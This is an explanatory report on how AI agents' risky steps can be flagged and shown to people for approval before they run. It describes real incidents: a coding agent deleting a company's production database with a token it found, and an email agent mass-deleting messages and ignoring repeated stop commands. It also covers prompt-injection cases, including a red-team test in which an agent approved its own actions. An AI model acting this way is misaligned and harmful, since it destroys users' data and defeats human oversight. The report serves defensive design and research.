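# Showing an AI agent's risky steps to a person before they run

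## Which agent steps are risky and how one is put to a person

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by acting on a computer. It runs commands, edits files and sends requests to online services, often over dozens of steps, and it chooses each step itself. Most steps are harmless, but a few can destroy data or open a private system to strangers before anyone watching could react. Developers and researchers have worked on ways to identify those steps and show them to a person, with reasons, before the agent runs them.

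The practice has no settled name. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), which presents a Microsoft Research prototype for people and agents working together, uses the term "action guards". *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) uses "approval gates", and some people call it a plan preview when the person sees the intended steps in advance. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents "checking in". The terms differ slightly in meaning, since a guard or gate is software that stops the agent, while an agent that checks in pauses on its own.

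### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depend on. The founder, Jer Crane, posted the fullest account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

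The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, it encountered a credential mismatch. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. This required an API token, a string of characters that authorises requests to a service, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also authorised every other operation in Railway's interface, including deletion. The agent sent a single request containing the command `volumeDelete` and a volume's identifier. According to Crane, it took nine seconds to delete the database and its backups, which Railway stored in the same volume.

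The next morning people arrived to pick up rental cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway restored the data on Sunday from off-site backups it kept for disasters. In the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), Railway's chief executive confirmed that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane.

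Crane wrote that Railway offers no way to limit what a token can do. Railway's Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that more limited tokens did exist, but conceded that the page for creating them did not make the choice obvious. The two companies agree that Railway's website held a deleted volume for 48 hours, during which the user could undo the deletion, and that the same command sent through the API took effect immediately, without a confirmation step.

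A person needed to see only the `volumeDelete` request, since Crane could have reversed everything the agent had done before it. But seeing the bare command might not have been enough. It identifies the volume by a string of letters and digits and doesn't include the word "production", so someone who knew the agent was working in staging could easily have approved it. To refuse with confidence, they would also have needed to know that the request permanently deletes a volume and its backups, that nobody asked for a deletion, and that the token comes from an unrelated file and gives access to the live system. A short text explaining such facts is called a rationale, and a step picked out for a person to decide on before it runs is called a surfaced step.

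### Between the model and the machine

A language model only produces text, so the software around it must carry out any action, such as deleting a file. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) calls this software the harness and describes it as the scaffolding that turns a model into a working agent. To act, the model writes a tool call, which is one concrete request such as a shell command (a line of text that tells the operating system to do something). The harness runs the call and returns the result, and the model writes the next call. Before running a call, the harness can refuse it or ask a person about it.

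A permission prompt is a question put to the user at that point. Answering the same prompt repeatedly is tedious, so harnesses let users store an allow rule, which lets matching calls run without a prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also has "ask" rules, which force a prompt, and "deny" rules, which forbid a call. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and applies the first rule that matches. A user can therefore allow a whole program and still forbid one dangerous use of it. A broad allow rule can let dangerous calls run without a prompt. For example, a rule that allows any Python command also allows a Python script that wipes a disk.

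According to the same documentation, the harness enforces these rules, not the model. In the PocketOS case, Cursor's agent had a written instruction never to run destructive git commands (git tracks versions of code) unless the user asked for them. Afterwards it produced a text that quoted the instruction and listed the ways it had violated its principles. An instruction in the prompt makes a bad step less likely, but it can't block the step if the model produces it anyway. Crane drew the same conclusion. He did not say whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands, so his account leaves open whether Cursor had no approval prompt or somebody had switched it off.

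### Five kinds of risky step

Five kinds of step recur in the lists that developers and researchers have drawn up.

A step uses elevated privileges when it runs with rights beyond those of the ordinary user account. For example, `sudo` runs the command that follows it as administrator. An ordinary account can mostly ruin only its own files, while an administrator can change any file on the machine, including the logs that would show what happened. On cloud services, the equivalent is granting a powerful role. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case from inside the company. Someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account, which an automated check caught.

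Service exposure means making a program or its data reachable by people or machines that could not reach it before. An agent might open a tunnel from a developer's laptop to the public internet so that a colleague can look at a test page. If the test database behind the page has no password, anyone who finds the address can copy it. Data can also get out without a tunnel. In another of Anthropic's internal cases, the agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to a company drive failed.

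A step adds an external dependency when it brings in code or a service from outside the project and relies on it. A notorious example is piping `curl` into `bash`, which downloads a script and immediately runs it. Nobody reads the script first, and whoever controls it can do anything on the machine that the agent could. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, Claude Code's automated check by default blocks downloading and running code this way but allows installing packages that the project's files already list.

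A persistent change stays in force after the task ends. If an agent adds a nightly job to `crontab`, the table of scheduled jobs on Linux and similar systems, the job will keep running until someone removes it. A new SSH key likewise lets its holder log in without a password until someone removes the key. The user closes the session and reasonably thinks the task is over, but the change remains. Goel's examples are a backdoor account and an edit to a configuration file that later affects live deployments.

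Destructive steps delete or overwrite something that is hard to restore. `rm -rf` followed by a folder's name removes the folder and everything in it with no confirmation prompt, and `git reset --hard` discards edits the user has not yet saved to the project's history. One of Claude Code's default rules blocks a forced delete if its target is a variable, a placeholder such as `$VAR`, whose value isn't shown, because a reader can't tell from the command what will be deleted. A person looking at PocketOS's volume identifier would have had much the same difficulty.

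A command's wording does not always show whether it is destructive. Railway users could reverse a volume deletion for two days if they made it through the website, but not if they made it through the programming interface. The blast radius, meaning how much a step could affect if it went wrong, also depends on the surroundings. The kinds of risky step overlap too, since a new administrator account is both a persistent change and a grant of elevated privileges. Some worrying steps do not fit well into any category. For example, finding and using a stray token, which made the PocketOS deletion possible, belongs under elevated privileges only loosely, and designers disagree about where to draw such boundaries.

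### Why an agent takes a dangerous step

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, distinguishes four causes.

The first cause is overeager behaviour, where the agent pursues the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked for a clean-up of old branches (parallel versions of a code project), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The second cause is a mistake about how much an action will affect, as when an agent treats a shared resource as if it existed only for testing. The third is prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in a file or web page and the agent follows them instead of the user's. A file might tell it to send the project's passwords to an outside address "for validation".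 The last cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it tests every model for it before release.

The PocketOS incident looks like a mixture of overeagerness and mistake. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and the agent used a credential it happened to find. Anthropic's log describes a similar case in which an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. The mistake was about what the deletion would affect. The agent later wrote that it had "guessed" that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. That explanation is weak evidence on its own, because models write such explanations on request after the event, and they may not match whatever produced the action. But it fits reasonably well with Abdelwahab's description of an agent that tried to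 fix one thing by deleting another.

Anthropic holds that the same defence, blocking the action, applies in all four cases. The cause matters more to a person who has to decide, because much of what they know about a step may come from the agent's own description. An overeager agent can describe its step accurately, and the only question is whether the user wants it. A mistaken agent would have wrongly described the PocketOS step as removing a staging volume. Under prompt injection or misalignment, the description may be intended to mislead. A rationale that the harness copies from the agent is therefore least reliable when the person most needs it.

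How often these causes lead to risky steps depends heavily on the model and the setting. Goel built a small agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, gave it five tools and ran each of four scenarios ten times without defences. In one scenario, the agent used the shell in four of the ten runs for a job that needed only file tools. In another, it followed instructions planted in a code repository in nine of the ten runs. Goel designed the scenarios to bring out the risks, and ten runs is a very small sample. Newer models differ widely in how well they resist planted instructions. Anthropic commissioned a test from the firm Trajectory Labs, which used versions from July 2026. Planted instructions succeeded in 0.09% of attempts against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, and in 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. Better resistance to planted instructions does not prevent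 overeager actions or honest mistakes, which can happen without an attacker.

### In the plan or at the tool call

Many agents can write a plan, a list of intended steps, before they act. A person can catch a dangerous step in the plan or later, when the harness is about to run the tool call.

Reading the plan lets the user see all the intended steps while they are still easy to change. In Magentic-UI, the plan is a series of plain-language instructions that the user can edit, and nothing runs until the user accepts it. Mozannar and colleagues argue that clearing up a misunderstanding at this stage is far easier than correcting it after the agent has worked for minutes or hours. A plan can also reveal steps that are harmless alone but dangerous together. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), a study of a family of agents, therefore recommends judging the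 generated plan and the sequence of actions together. It describes attackers who use phrases such as "urgent fault recovery" to make a request for administrator rights look like routine maintenance. It recommends requiring confirmation or human approval for any sequence that involves `sudo`, permission changes, service restarts or scheduled tasks.

But a plan describes what the agent intends to do before the exact commands exist. "Fix the staging credentials" could lead to many different commands. Agents also run into obstacles that the plan doesn't cover. According to Crane, the agent made the deletion in response to the credential mismatch, so a plan written at the start of the task would probably not have included a deletion to mark as risky.

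A prompt at the tool call shows the person the exact command that will run. But they see it in isolation, in the middle of other work, as perhaps one of dozens of prompts. People pay less attention as prompts accumulate, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts. This suggests that people engage more with plans, but the gap probably exaggerates the difference in vigilance, because a user may reject a plan to get a different design, and most prompts are for commands that should be approved.

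A harness can ask for approval both of the plan and of individual actions. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, an employee has an agent book a shuttle to work. She corrects the booking link and the pick-up spot in the plan, and later approves the booking itself. In Claude Code, a user who has accepted a plan can either approve each edit by hand or switch to auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. Most new sessions now start in auto mode, so many people who approve a plan will see few prompts after it.

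### Misses and false alarms

A fixed list of commands, a second model or the agent itself can pick out the steps worth showing to a person. Any such screen has a false-negative rate, which is the share of dangerous steps it lets through, and a false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless steps it flags.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls, of which 10 are dangerous. A screen flags 8 of the dangerous calls and 99 of the 990 harmless ones, so its false-negative rate is 20% and its false-positive rate is 10%. If every flag produces a prompt, the user sees 107 prompts, and about one in thirteen concerns a dangerous call. If the false-positive rate falls to 1% while the screen misses the same two dangerous calls, the user sees about 18 prompts, and nearly half concern dangerous calls. Because dangerous calls are rare, the false-positive rate largely determines how many prompts the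 user sees and what share of them concern real dangers. Lowering it usually lets more dangerous calls through.

The false-negative rate is also much harder to measure. The tests Anthropic reported in March 2026 used 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees but only 52 real overeager actions, because someone had to catch each one in a real session. With 52 cases, one more miss raises the rate by about two percentage points. Both rates count every step equally, so losing a scratch file counts as much as losing a production database.

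### Four views

People who build and study agents disagree about who or what should screen an agent's actions, and about how much should reach the user. One view is that a person should approve every dangerous action just before it runs. Crane asked for this after the deletion, when he called for confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself. Others want the agent to present its plan with a few steps marked and explained, so that the user focuses on those. Anthropic's auto mode is built on the view that an automated reviewer should judge the actions and only rarely turn to a person. Railway's changes after the incident point towards giving an agent narrow credentials and having it work on systems that can reverse what it does, so that a dangerous step does little harm even when nobody stops it.

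## The case for a person's approval of every dangerous action

In the strongest version of this view, the people who design or operate an agent write a fixed list of dangerous actions, which the agent cannot change. Software outside the model holds every action on the list until a person approves or rejects it. This leaves a record of who allowed each dangerous action. It should also work when the agent is confused or manipulated, because the software checks the action itself and ignores the agent's arguments for it.

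### Summer Yue's inbox

Many people try to get the same protection by telling the agent to ask first. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, did this in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage email and calendars. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her posts on his blog. Yue had told the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness condenses the earlier part of a long session to fit the model's limited input. By Yue's account, her instruction was lost in the process.

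The agent began deleting emails in bulk. Yue's screenshot shows that she told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m., but it kept issuing commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. A machine-written database entry, the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Ahmed reported in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026) that Yue admitted to a "rookie mistake".

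Yue's instruction was only text in the model's input, so compaction could remove it when space ran out. If the harness had held every command that moves an email to the trash until she answered, the first one would have waited even after compaction. Her messages telling the agent to stop were also only text, and they didn't work.

### From tool call to recorded decision

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, publishes advice on building such a gate. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run without a person. Medium-risk actions also run, but the system notifies the operator. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. Designers write the tiers as rules, and a gateway between the agent and its tools applies them before any action runs. For example, an agent that manages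 a customer database could read a record immediately. It could also change a phone number, but the operator would be notified. A request to delete a table would wait at the gateway for approval.

The stopped request then has to reach a person. In one design from AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, the system pauses the task and sends a token, a code that identifies the paused step, to a separate approval application. A reviewer reads the request there and approves or rejects it. The task resumes or fails only after the application returns the answer with the token. The application holds the credentials for returning the answer, so the reviewer never handles them.

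AWS recommends showing the reviewer the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of the agent's actions so far. This can be too much for a phone notification, so the system should store the information before notifying anyone and let the reviewer open it from the approval screen.

If the reviewer doesn't answer within a set time, the system can pass the request to a second reviewer or fall back on a safe default, which AWS says is typically to block the operation. If silence counted as approval, the approval step would only delay the dangerous action. The system logs who decided, when it notified them, when they answered, and what they approved or refused.

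AWS also insists that fixed rules ultimately determine which requests are risky. Planted instructions could mislead a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent, causing it to mark a dangerous request as safe. A model may assess the risk, but a fixed rule must re-check its assessment. The rules can take into account the time of day, the frequency of requests and recent anomalies, as well as the type of action.

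Some harnesses assign tiers using labels on the tools themselves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes two such labels in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. One marks a tool as read-only and the other marks it as destructive, and the harness uses them to assign the gate automatically. This saves work, but the labels come from whoever supplied the tool, and a wrong label can lead to the wrong gate. In the guide's scheme, custom rules can therefore override the labels.

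### Who answers for the action

When an agent does harm, several parties can plausibly blame each other. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the company that deployed the agent could have required approval for its actions, the user could have refused to let it buy anything, and the airline could have asked for a person's consent. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, so that someone has a reason to prevent it.

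If a person must approve an action before it runs, that person is an obvious candidate for who was responsible. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, discussed Yue's case at a technology conference and complained of "accountability laundering", in which companies blame the algorithm. Ahmed's report suggests that this excuse is harder to use if an audit can trace what went wrong and who was responsible. A log of approvals would be part of that trace.

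But requiring approval can also shift blame onto someone who had no real chance to prevent the harm, as Shavit and colleagues recognise in their example. Anyone who had approved the PocketOS deletion after seeing only a volume identifier would have been in that position. AWS warns that review becomes a formality when reviewers see only the proposed action, without the reasoning, the data behind it or the likely consequences. The accountability argument therefore holds only if the approver gets a usable rationale.

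Who approves the action also matters. In a coding tool, the approver is usually the user who set the task, which makes sense when the main worry is an overeager agent. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives an example where this would fail. A malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch on a company's devices and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to delete the logs and does so. Asking the insider for approval would not have helped, so the request would have had to go to someone else. AWS's design can send requests to separate reviewers and require more than one approval.

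### What governments advise

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber intelligence agency, wrote the guidance with agencies from the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The American agency CISA (2026) announced it on May 1, 2026.

The agencies come close to the strong version of this view. They want the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval. They also want organisations to prevent agents from carrying out any high-impact action without prior approval. They suggest checkpoints for actions such as system resets, network egress (sending data out of the network) and the deletion of critical records. A request to delete logs should wait for a person's review, which protects the evidence a later investigation would need.

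ASD and its partners suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. They also advise against letting agents change their own privileges. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, so they don't treat approval as a justification for risky uses. In August, after an incident with an agent, ASD (2026) gave individuals similar advice and recommended that a person review and approve what agents do. This advice comes from security practice, so it shows broad official support for approval but doesn't measure how much harm approval prevents.

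Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks organisations to set checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and any boundaries the user has defined. Unusual behaviour is hard to put on a list of commands, but AWS's rules about timing and frequency could catch some of it, such as an agent suddenly deleting hundreds of records at night.

### What goes on the list

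Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype, shows why a simple list of tools may not be enough. Its developers label each type of action as always, never or maybe irreversible. The system asks the user before uploading a file, which is always irreversible, but scrolls a page without asking because scrolling never is. Clicking a button is labeled "maybe" because one button opens a menu and another places an order. For these actions, a language model judges whether to ask the user. This keeps the system usable on ordinary websites, but AWS's rule would forbid leaving the final decision to a model.

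Mozannar and colleagues tested the prototype on 24 adversarial scenarios, including requests to read private keys, fake browser updates and websites with planted instructions. None succeeded with the default settings. The team then disabled the protections and ran the agent on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. By varying the planted text, they got it to send out private keys and to log into its own web interface and approve its own actions. A gate outside the model therefore works only if the agent can't press the approval button itself. The result for the default settings is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much approval contributed, because the prototype also ran the agent in isolated containers with a browser that had none of the user's logins. Even an approved attack could not have reached much.

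Other lists are shorter and more rigid. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* lists triggers such as `sudo`, scheduled tasks and changes to how users authenticate. The list is suited to its purpose of stopping attackers who talk an agent into using more privileges. As a general list it would have a large gap, because it omits deleting data, and the PocketOS deletion would have run without asking for approval.

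*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes which actions need a user's approval in a web portal where scientists use coding agents to run large computations on shared machines. The agent can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. Submitting a workflow, a set of linked computing jobs, always requires the user's confirmation, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine shell commands. Writing anywhere else in the user's home directory also always requires confirmation, because the agent could otherwise edit its own permission settings. One submission can start hundreds of jobs, so a single prompt can cover all of them.

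Every job also runs under the user's own account, and the scheduler records it as theirs. The portal has an "autopilot" level at which the agent acts without confirmation, but the team has not moved any type of action to it. Their case studies show that the approval rules operate as designed, but not whether scientists refuse the submissions they should.

Any list of dangerous actions will miss some that its designers didn't foresee. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a scheme in which the harness applies its deny and allow rules, then sends everything the rules don't cover to a person. An unfamiliar command then produces a prompt instead of running by default. This is safer, but the user has to answer more prompts until someone extends the allow list.

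Neither default helps if the action doesn't pass through the gate. PocketOS's agent used a token it had found to send its request straight to Railway. A gate that covered only the agent's approved database tools would not have intercepted it. To catch the request, the harness would have had to inspect shell commands or outgoing network traffic, or Railway would have had to require confirmation itself, as Crane wanted.

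### The number of prompts

The main objection is that a person who must approve every dangerous action will get too many prompts and may start approving them out of habit. Cautious designers tend to make the list of dangerous actions long. One page of AWS's guidance lets medium-risk actions run with a notice, while the other recommends a reviewer's approval even for low-risk writes. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 tool calls in an afternoon: 130 read files, 66 edit project files and 4 change a live system. The user gets 70 prompts if every write needs approval, but only 4 if edits to project files run freely. Network egress could be an even broader trigger, because an agent sends data out whenever it queries a website.

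Defenders of the view reply that the list of actions needing approval can be short. Pegasus AI Studio's rules suggest exempting ordinary work inside the project and requiring approval where the agent commits shared resources or could change its own permissions. AWS itself warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* also suggests batching actions, so that five file writes appear as one request.

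Users disagree about what belongs on a short list of actions that need approval. Mozannar and colleagues had 12 people use Magentic-UI for several tasks, including ordering a pizza. Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to the basket, while two preferred more approvals than were strictly needed. Participants singled out payments, sending emails and subscriptions as actions worth a prompt. Four wanted a third option besides approving or refusing, presumably so that they could change the action. Published lists differ too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* lets an agent send an email and notify the user afterwards, on the grounds that this is recoverable, whereas AWS classes external communications as higher-risk operations. AWS's classification seems safer, since an email containing confidential data does harm as soon as someone reads it.

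A list of actions that need approval can also shrink with use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* proposes tracking approvals and considering automatic permission for actions that users always approve. But a perfect approval record may mean either that the action is harmless or that nobody is reading the prompts. AWS is more careful with such standing permissions. It wants each one recorded, revocable and tied to a specific command, set of parameters or resource. It also says higher-risk operations should either never qualify or require fresh confirmation at regular intervals.

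## The case for marking a few risky steps in the plan

A person who approves every dangerous action separately may be interrupted dozens of times. Supporters of marking risky steps in the plan would rather have the person make most of those decisions together, before work begins. The agent writes its plan, a screen marks the few steps that could do serious harm, and the person approves, changes or refuses each one. The person can read the rest of the plan but doesn't have to study it.

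A plan shows how the steps fit together. Suppose an agent intends to delete a database table and, four steps later, set up nightly backups. A person who saw the two commands an hour apart might well approve both. In the plan, they can see that the backups should come first and fix the order by moving one line. They also read the plan only once, soon after setting the task, when they still remember what they asked for.

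### How to pick out the steps

Existing tools do parts of this work. *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes Safiron, a model trained to label a plan as harmless or risky, name the kind of risk and briefly explain it. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) presents a plan-review tool in which the agent highlights its important decisions and gives its reasons and the alternatives it rejected. A full screening procedure could combine these ideas.

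The screen begins by splitting the plan into steps that each do one thing. "Set up the database" might include creating one table and deleting another. If a person could sensibly approve one part of a step and refuse the other, the step should be split in two.

For each step, the screen then predicts the target and the effect. The target is the exact thing that will change, such as one table in one database on one machine. The effect is what will be different afterwards. Coding agents usually explore a project before they write a plan, so they can look up many of the relevant facts, such as how many rows a table has or whether a server has a public address. If the screen can't predict what a step will change, that is a reason to show the step to the person.

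Next, the screen compares the predicted effect with the five kinds of risky step: elevated privileges, service exposure, external dependencies, persistent changes and destruction. Fixed rules can recognise `sudo` or `DROP TABLE`, but a language model has to infer what a vague line in the plan, such as "clean up the old data", is likely to involve.

Many plans will have too many flagged steps, so the screen ranks them by likely harm and by how hard they are to undo. One simple method is to score each step from 1 to 3 on both measures and multiply the two scores. The screen keeps only the few highest-ranked steps, though designers disagree about how many to keep. A fixed limit alone would be dangerous. If eight steps could each destroy data, the screen should show all eight or send the plan back to the agent for a safer version.

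The person then needs a rationale for each step shown, giving the action, its exact target, its consequence, how to recover if something goes wrong, and any safer alternative. Where possible, the harness should check these facts itself instead of copying them from the agent.

Finally, the harness stores the command, its target and the permissions it may run with, and the approval covers only that combination. For example, approval to delete a test table does not allow the agent to delete any other table.

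### A dashboard on the office server

Suppose someone asks an agent to put a sales dashboard on the office server so that colleagues can open it in their browsers. The agent inspects the server without changing anything, then writes a 12-step plan. The illustrative scores below multiply a step's likely harm by how hard the step is to undo.

| Step | Intended action | Kind of risk | Score | Surfaced |
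|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the project's files and settings | None | | No |
| 2 | Check that the server has enough disk space | None | | No |
| 3 | Download the dashboard program's installation script and run it as root | Elevated privileges, external dependency | 3 × 3 = 9 | Yes |
| 4 | Create a separate Python environment in the project folder | None | | No |
| 5 | Install a charting package that the project does not yet use | External dependency | 1 × 2 = 2 | No |
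| 6 | Write the queries that fetch the sales figures | None | | No |
| 7 | Drop the table `sales_targets` and create it again with two more columns | Destructive step | 2 × 3 = 6 | Yes |
| 8 | Import this year's targets from a spreadsheet | None | | No |
| 9 | Start the dashboard and test it on the server itself | None | | No |
| 10 | Open port 8080 to all addresses | Service exposure, elevated privileges, persistent change | 3 × 3 = 9 | Yes |
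| 11 | Add a service that starts the dashboard at boot | Persistent change, elevated privileges | 1 × 1 = 1 | No |
| 12 | Write a short guide for colleagues | None | | No |

Five of the 12 steps match at least one kind of risk, and the screen surfaces three of them. The person might see these rationales:

> This step runs the supplier's installation script as root on `office-srv`. The script can change any file on the server, including the shared accounts folder. The supplier's uninstaller removes the program but may leave other changes behind. It would be safer to install the program from the operating system's own package list, which the server already trusts.

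> Drop the table `sales_targets` in the database `office` on `office-srv`. This permanently deletes 412 rows that staff typed in by hand. The server has no backup of them. It would be safer to add the two new columns to the existing table, which keeps the rows.

> This step would open port 8080 on `office-srv` to all addresses. The server has a public internet address and the dashboard has no login, so anyone who finds it could read the sales figures. Closing the port takes seconds but does not recover copied data. Step 11 would start the dashboard again after every restart. Opening the port only to the office network would be safer.

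The rationale for the database step matters most here, because the plan makes the step look routine. "Create it again with two more columns" sounds like an improvement, and a reader could easily miss that the old rows disappear. The rationale for the port shows the benefit of reading steps together. Starting the service at boot is fairly harmless if the dashboard is private, but prolongs the exposure if it is public.

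The charting package ranks low because it is widely used, the plan fixes its version, and the agent installs it only in the project's environment. Deleting that environment removes the package, but that wouldn't help if a malicious package had stolen the database password as soon as it ran. An unfamiliar package should rank much higher, especially if its name is one letter away from a popular one. The boot service runs under an account without administrator rights, and one command turns it off. If it ran as root, it would also belong near the top. The other seven steps read information, write files in the project folder, run a local test or fill a newly created table.

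If the person chooses the safer alternative each time, they change three lines of the plan before anything on the server has changed. The screen then has to check the revised plan, because the new steps may affect others. For example, importing this year's targets was harmless when the table was going to be empty. Now the old rows will still be there, so the import must add rows without overwriting any.

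The approvals are also specific. For the port, the harness stores a command that lets only the office network's addresses reach port 8080 on `office-srv`. If the agent later asks to run `sudo ufw allow 8080/tcp`, which opens the port in the server's firewall to everyone, that command doesn't match the stored one, so the harness asks the person again.

### What developers do with a plan

Marking risky steps only works if people read them. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans that coding agents write for them. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or passing them through. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then inspected the resulting code line by line. Another read at most one page before accepting a plan, and said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

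Five of the ten had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the result or expected to inspect it later. That is reasonable for ordinary code, which a developer can read and revert before anyone uses it. It fails for a step like dropping the sales targets, because the rows are gone by the time anyone inspects the result.

Careful reading isn't always enough either. One practitioner described a plan that relied on a connection the company's network didn't allow. The restriction was documented deep in another team's wiki, and the agent had overlooked it. Waypoint, the tool Felder and colleagues then built, therefore makes the agent list its assumptions and the evidence for each. The evidence may be a file in the project, a named outside source or a test the agent will run later. For an assumption without evidence, the agent must state in the plan what happens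 if it is false.

Waypoint also flags decisions that depart from the request or from usual practice, and those that affect a public interface or a security boundary. It puts the detailed edits and commands in collapsible sections. Reviewers can comment on any part of the plan, edit it directly or reject a decision. Accepting the plan accepts every decision they haven't rejected, because Felder and colleagues wanted to avoid a string of confirmations that people would click through. This makes sense for most design choices, but an explicit answer seems worth the extra click for the few steps that could destroy data or expose a server.

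In an experiment, 16 developers each planned two features for an open-source bookmark manager. They used Waypoint for one feature and the built-in plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for the other. They made 83 separate requests or comments on the Waypoint plans and 54 on the others. With Waypoint, they asked for tests or evidence 20 times rather than 6, and corrected or added required behaviour 15 times rather than 7. They made fewer comments about how the plan was presented. On a five-point scale, they rated their control at 4.13 with Waypoint and 3.25 without it, and their ability to judge the plan's assumptions at 3.81 with it and 3.13 without.

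The closer review took longer, with developers and agents spending an average of 18.0 minutes reviewing and revising a Waypoint plan, compared with 8.2 minutes in the built-in modes. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without help, which took an average of 21.7 minutes and cost $4.15 for Waypoint plans, compared with 15.0 minutes and $3.29 for the others. Ten extra minutes of review is a lot for a small bug fix, and one participant said he would use the faster built-in mode for those, but it is not much time when the agent is about to change a server that a whole office uses.

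The features were ordinary, so the experiment doesn't show whether marked plans help people stop a dangerous step. Waypoint also changed how the agent wrote and carried out the plan as well as how the developer saw it, so the gains may not come from the marking. Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan without further changes, but they did not score significantly better on a quiz about the code and the plan. If a clearer layout makes people more confident without improving their understanding, it could also make them more willing to approve a bad step.

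### How well models find the danger

The person can decide only on the steps that the screen finds. To measure how well models detect risk before anything runs, Huang and colleagues built Pre-Exec Bench, a test set of 1,001 harmless plans and 671 risky ones. Language models wrote the plans and then inserted the risks in one of four ways: altering a single action, replacing several, abandoning the task for a harmful goal, or adding a harmful detour but keeping the original final action. Three human reviewers had to agree before a plan entered the set.

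General-purpose models did badly. GPT-5 caught 99% of the risky plans but classified only 42.5% of all plans correctly. That is about 711 of the 1,672 plans. Some 664 of those were risky plans, so it correctly passed only about 46 of the 1,001 harmless ones and flagged the other 95%. The same calculation gives the false-positive rates for other models:

| Model | Risky plans caught | Harmless plans flagged |
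|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 31% |
| Safiron | 97% | 7% |

Safiron is a much smaller model, with about 8 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues first trained it on labelled examples, then used rewards to train it further. It received the full reward for recognising a harmless plan or naming the right risk in a harmful one, and half the reward for noticing a risk but putting it in the wrong category. Its result suggests that a small, specialised model can screen plans without flagging nearly all of them.

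But the comparison favours Safiron. It was trained on artificial plans whose risks were created with the same four methods as the test's, while the general models were not. Those models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the test is weak evidence of what the best current models can do. In addition, 40% of the test plans were risky, a far higher share than most users will encounter. If only 20 of 1,000 plans were risky, Safiron's error rates would produce about 19 correct warnings and 66 false ones.

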